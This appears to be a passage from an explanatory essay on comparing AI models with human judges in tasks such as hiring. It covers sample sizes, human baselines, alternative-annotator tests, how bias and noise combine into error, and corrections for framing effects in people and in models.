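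Having each person judge more transcripts reduces the number of people needed, but not proportionally. Suppose half of the noise variance comes from some people being stricter than others about everybody. Averaging each person's verdicts on ten transcripts cuts the other half to a tenth of its size but doesn't reduce the variance from strictness. The number of people needed per wording therefore falls only from 44 to about 24.

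More model runs can't make up for too few transcripts. If the shift varies from one target to the next with a standard deviation of one point, 25 transcripts will give the average shift to within about 0.4 points in either direction, and 100 will give it to within about 0.2, however many times the model is run on each transcript.

### Which people, and how well described

Researchers who compare AI systems with people often say little about the people. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests for models that interpret images. Only 49 of the reports included a human baseline. Of those 49, one gave the participants' time limit, and one gave their screen resolution.

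Some human baselines also use very few people. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked each of 15 models 200 questions three times and compared them with one volunteer, who had exactly one minute per question. The volunteer used the same answer format as the models, which is good practice, but one person can't show how much people differ. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues found that such problems were widespread, including small or convenience samples, different sets of questions for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty.

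*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, lists what a report should state about its human baseline: how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them, what qualifications they had, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical. This information would be just as useful in a study of hiring.

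Burnell and colleagues aim to compare AI with people in general, so they want a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. An employer deciding whether to use a model needs to compare it with whoever would otherwise read the transcripts. Students and federal judges decided the war crimes appeal differently, so the choice of human baseline could reverse the conclusion.

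### Replacing a person or beating one

A model can be good enough to replace a person without being better than that person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether a model is good enough. It needs at least three people who have judged the same items. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model's judgments or that person's are closer to the others' judgments.

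Suppose three recruiters score the museum applicant seven, six and five, and a model scores her six. When the test leaves out the recruiter who gave the seven, the remaining scores are six and five, and the model's six is closer to them than the recruiter's seven. The model also does better than the recruiter who gave the five, and ties with the one who gave the six. Over many applicants, the test counts how often the model does at least as well as each recruiter and how often each recruiter does at least as well as the model.

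The test then makes an allowance for the model being cheaper. The model beats a recruiter if its share is significantly higher than the recruiter's share minus this allowance, which Calderon and colleagues suggest setting at 20 percentage points for experts and 10 for crowd workers. The model passes if it beats at least half of the recruiters, so it can pass while being somewhat worse than the experts it would replace.

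To test the claim that a model outperforms people, Calderon and colleagues remove the allowance and score both the model and the people against known correct answers. They also count how many people the model outscores. If a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model scores above the human average of 60 but outscores only one of the three people.

They say that 50 to 100 items are usually enough for the replacement test, but a study of wording may need far more verdicts, as the table above suggests.

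*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to cases where different people judge different items. The test replaces one of three human verdicts on each item with the model's and checks whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. The researchers tried 18 models on 20 datasets, though not every model on every dataset. With the default prompting method, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Counting each model's best method on each dataset raised the number to 95. Some of that improvement may be luck, so an employer who tries several prompts and keeps the best should check that prompt on new transcripts.

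Both tests use human verdicts as the standard, so neither can detect an error that people and the model share, such as when a form's lenient wording raises all scores by a point. Omar and colleagues acknowledge this general problem and also warn against using their test when people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed once human agreement fell below 0.1, and they recommend agreement of at least 0.2. The professionals who diagnosed the seven life-story interviews reached only 0.11 on a similar measure, so a model could have passed such a test on those interviews without being very useful.

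### How the procedure decides the winner

With an outside criterion, researchers can calculate how far verdicts are from the truth. The mean squared error has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise variance

Averaging several verdicts reduces the noise but not the bias. In an invented example, a generous wording puts people's scores 0.3 points above the truth and a model's scores 0.6 points above it, and the opposite wording puts them equally far below. The noise is independent across verdicts, with a standard deviation of 1.0 for people and 0.2 for the model.

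One person's mean squared error is 0.3² + 1.0², or 1.09, and one model run's is 0.6² + 0.2², or 0.40. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Procedure | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict, one wording | 1.09 | 0.40 |
| Average of four verdicts, one wording | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Average over both wordings | 0.25 (four people) | 0.02 (two runs) |

Wording affects the model twice as much as it affects people in every row, but the model does better than people in the first row, slightly worse in the second and much better in the third. Averaging helps people most because their main problem is noise, while using both wordings helps the model most because its main problem is bias, and opposite biases cancel.

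A real employer couldn't count on the effects of the two wordings cancelling exactly. If the generous wording adds 0.6 points and the harsh one subtracts only 0.2, the model's average over both is 0.2 points too high, and the error for two runs is 0.06 instead of 0.02, which is still very good. The model may also misjudge the same applicant in the same way every time, whatever the wording, and that would be more serious. If those misjudgments have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, they add 0.36 to each of the model's error figures, and four people then have a lower error than two runs in the last row. Running the model again wouldn't reduce this error, but adding another recruiter could, because they may read the applicant differently.

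But recruiters can share misreadings too. If their errors correlate at 0.2 instead of being independent, the error for four people under one wording rises from 0.34 to 0.49, and the model has the lower error in the second row too.

How the employer uses the scores also matters. If the museum only wants to rank its applicants, and the wording shifts all their scores equally, only the noise matters, and the original model would be better than the same number of people in every row.

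### Making a judge consider the other side

If a judge could correct for the wording alone, there would be no need for the extra work of asking under both wordings. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this kind of correction in two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence on social issues and the other on how they test an impression of someone's personality. Some participants were told to consider the opposite possibility, and others received materials that made it more noticeable. Both approaches corrected bias better than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

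This is plausible, because an instruction to be fair doesn't identify what people are overlooking. It also fits Bassok and Trope's finding that people stopped favoring questions about one trait when they had read about its opposite too. But Lord and colleagues did not test equivalent wordings of a request for a verdict, so we can't infer from their result how much of a wording shift the technique would remove.

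Related experiments mostly support the same conclusion. In *Perspective Taking and Stereotype Maintenance*, interviewers who took another person's perspective asked for more information that could contradict the trait they were testing for. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that a suggested figure influenced experts less after they had listed arguments against it. This is encouraging for recruiters, who are also expected to have expertise.

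Some instructions have also failed. Carruth (2008), in *Assessing impact of instruction treatments on positive test selection in hypothesis testing*, gave people several instructions meant to stop them from testing only the cases they expected to fit their hypothesis, and none had any effect. The task was artificial and did not involve judging people. Davies's study is closer to the museum's problem, and the students in it gave about the same ratings whether they listed examples on both sides or listed nothing. If people think of supporting examples first, the instruction may come too late to change their minds.

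*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) applies a similar correction to models through a series of prompts. The model answers a question, rewrites the question with the opposite framing, writes a short guideline for answering both versions fairly, and revises its first answer. The researchers measured how much social bias a model showed under favorable and unfavorable wordings, and called the difference the framing disparity.

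One test describes two people from different social groups and asks a question that the description doesn't settle, so the right answer is "unknown". Averaged over eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the method reduced the framing disparity on this test by 92%. The improvement was smaller on requests that invited harmful stereotypes. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap in the rate of harmful replies fell from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points.

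The opposite framing sometimes added little. Lim and colleagues also ran Llama with the guideline and the revision but without the rewritten question, and this was enough to reduce the gap in harmful replies to 1.9 points. For questions about disability, on a scale from −100 to 100, the disparity fell from 12.3 points to 3.4 without the rewritten question and to 0.2 with it. For questions about gender, the rewritten question hardly helped, lowering the disparity from 2.8 points to 2.5.

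A model that always answered "unknown" would get a perfect score on the first test, but it would be useless to a museum that has to choose between applicants. A correction for hiring must leave the judge able to tell people apart. Some of the opposite framings also differ in meaning. Lim and colleagues pair "men are more rational than women" with "women are more emotional than men", but someone could believe one and not the other.

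The method also makes four calls to the model for each question. With the same number of calls, an employer could ask the question twice in each of two equivalent wordings and average the answers. Lim and colleagues did not compare their method with this approach, so it is unclear whether having the model reconsider works better than averaging.

### What each claim needs

People who say that models are worse judges than humans may mean that models are more sensitive to wording, less reliable or less accurate, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

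| Claim about a model | Evidence needed | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| More sensitive to wording | A larger shift than people's in scale points, on the same targets under equivalent wordings | A larger share of variance, or a large shift with no human comparison |
| Less reliable | Lower agreement between repeated verdicts on the same targets, with the same rule for what counts as a repeat | A large wording shift |
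| Less accurate | A larger error against an outside criterion, under the procedure the employer would use | Disagreement with people |

A comparison of sensitivity should include the shift for each target, because a wording that helps some people and hurts others may leave the average unchanged. But noise can also produce such shifts. Suppose five people judge each transcript under each wording, with a noise of one point, and the wording has no effect. The two averages for a transcript will still differ by about half a point by chance. For a model with a noise of 0.2 points and five runs per wording, they will differ by about 0.1 points. Researchers have to subtract the differences they would expect from noise, or they will overstate people's sensitivity.

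To measure reliability, the researchers must decide what counts as a repeat. They can run the same model again, use another model, or have the same recruiter judge the transcript again a month later. They must also say whether the wording stays the same. In the invented case, suppose the applicants' true scores have a variance of 2.0. If every judge gets the same wording, the correlation between two verdicts on each applicant is 0.67 for two people and 0.98 for two runs of the model. If a coin toss decides the wording each time, the correlations fall to 0.65 and 0.83. The model's reliability falls more because the model is more sensitive to wording, but it is still higher than that of people.

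The claim about accuracy is the hardest to support, because it needs the acquaintances' answers, the job records or some other outside criterion. Without one, comparing equivalent wordings can only show the minimum error. If the model's averages under two wordings are 1.2 points apart, its average squared bias across them is at least 0.36. For people whose averages are 0.6 points apart, the minimum is 0.09. They could still be less accurate than the model if, for example, they overrate everyone by about two points under both wordings.
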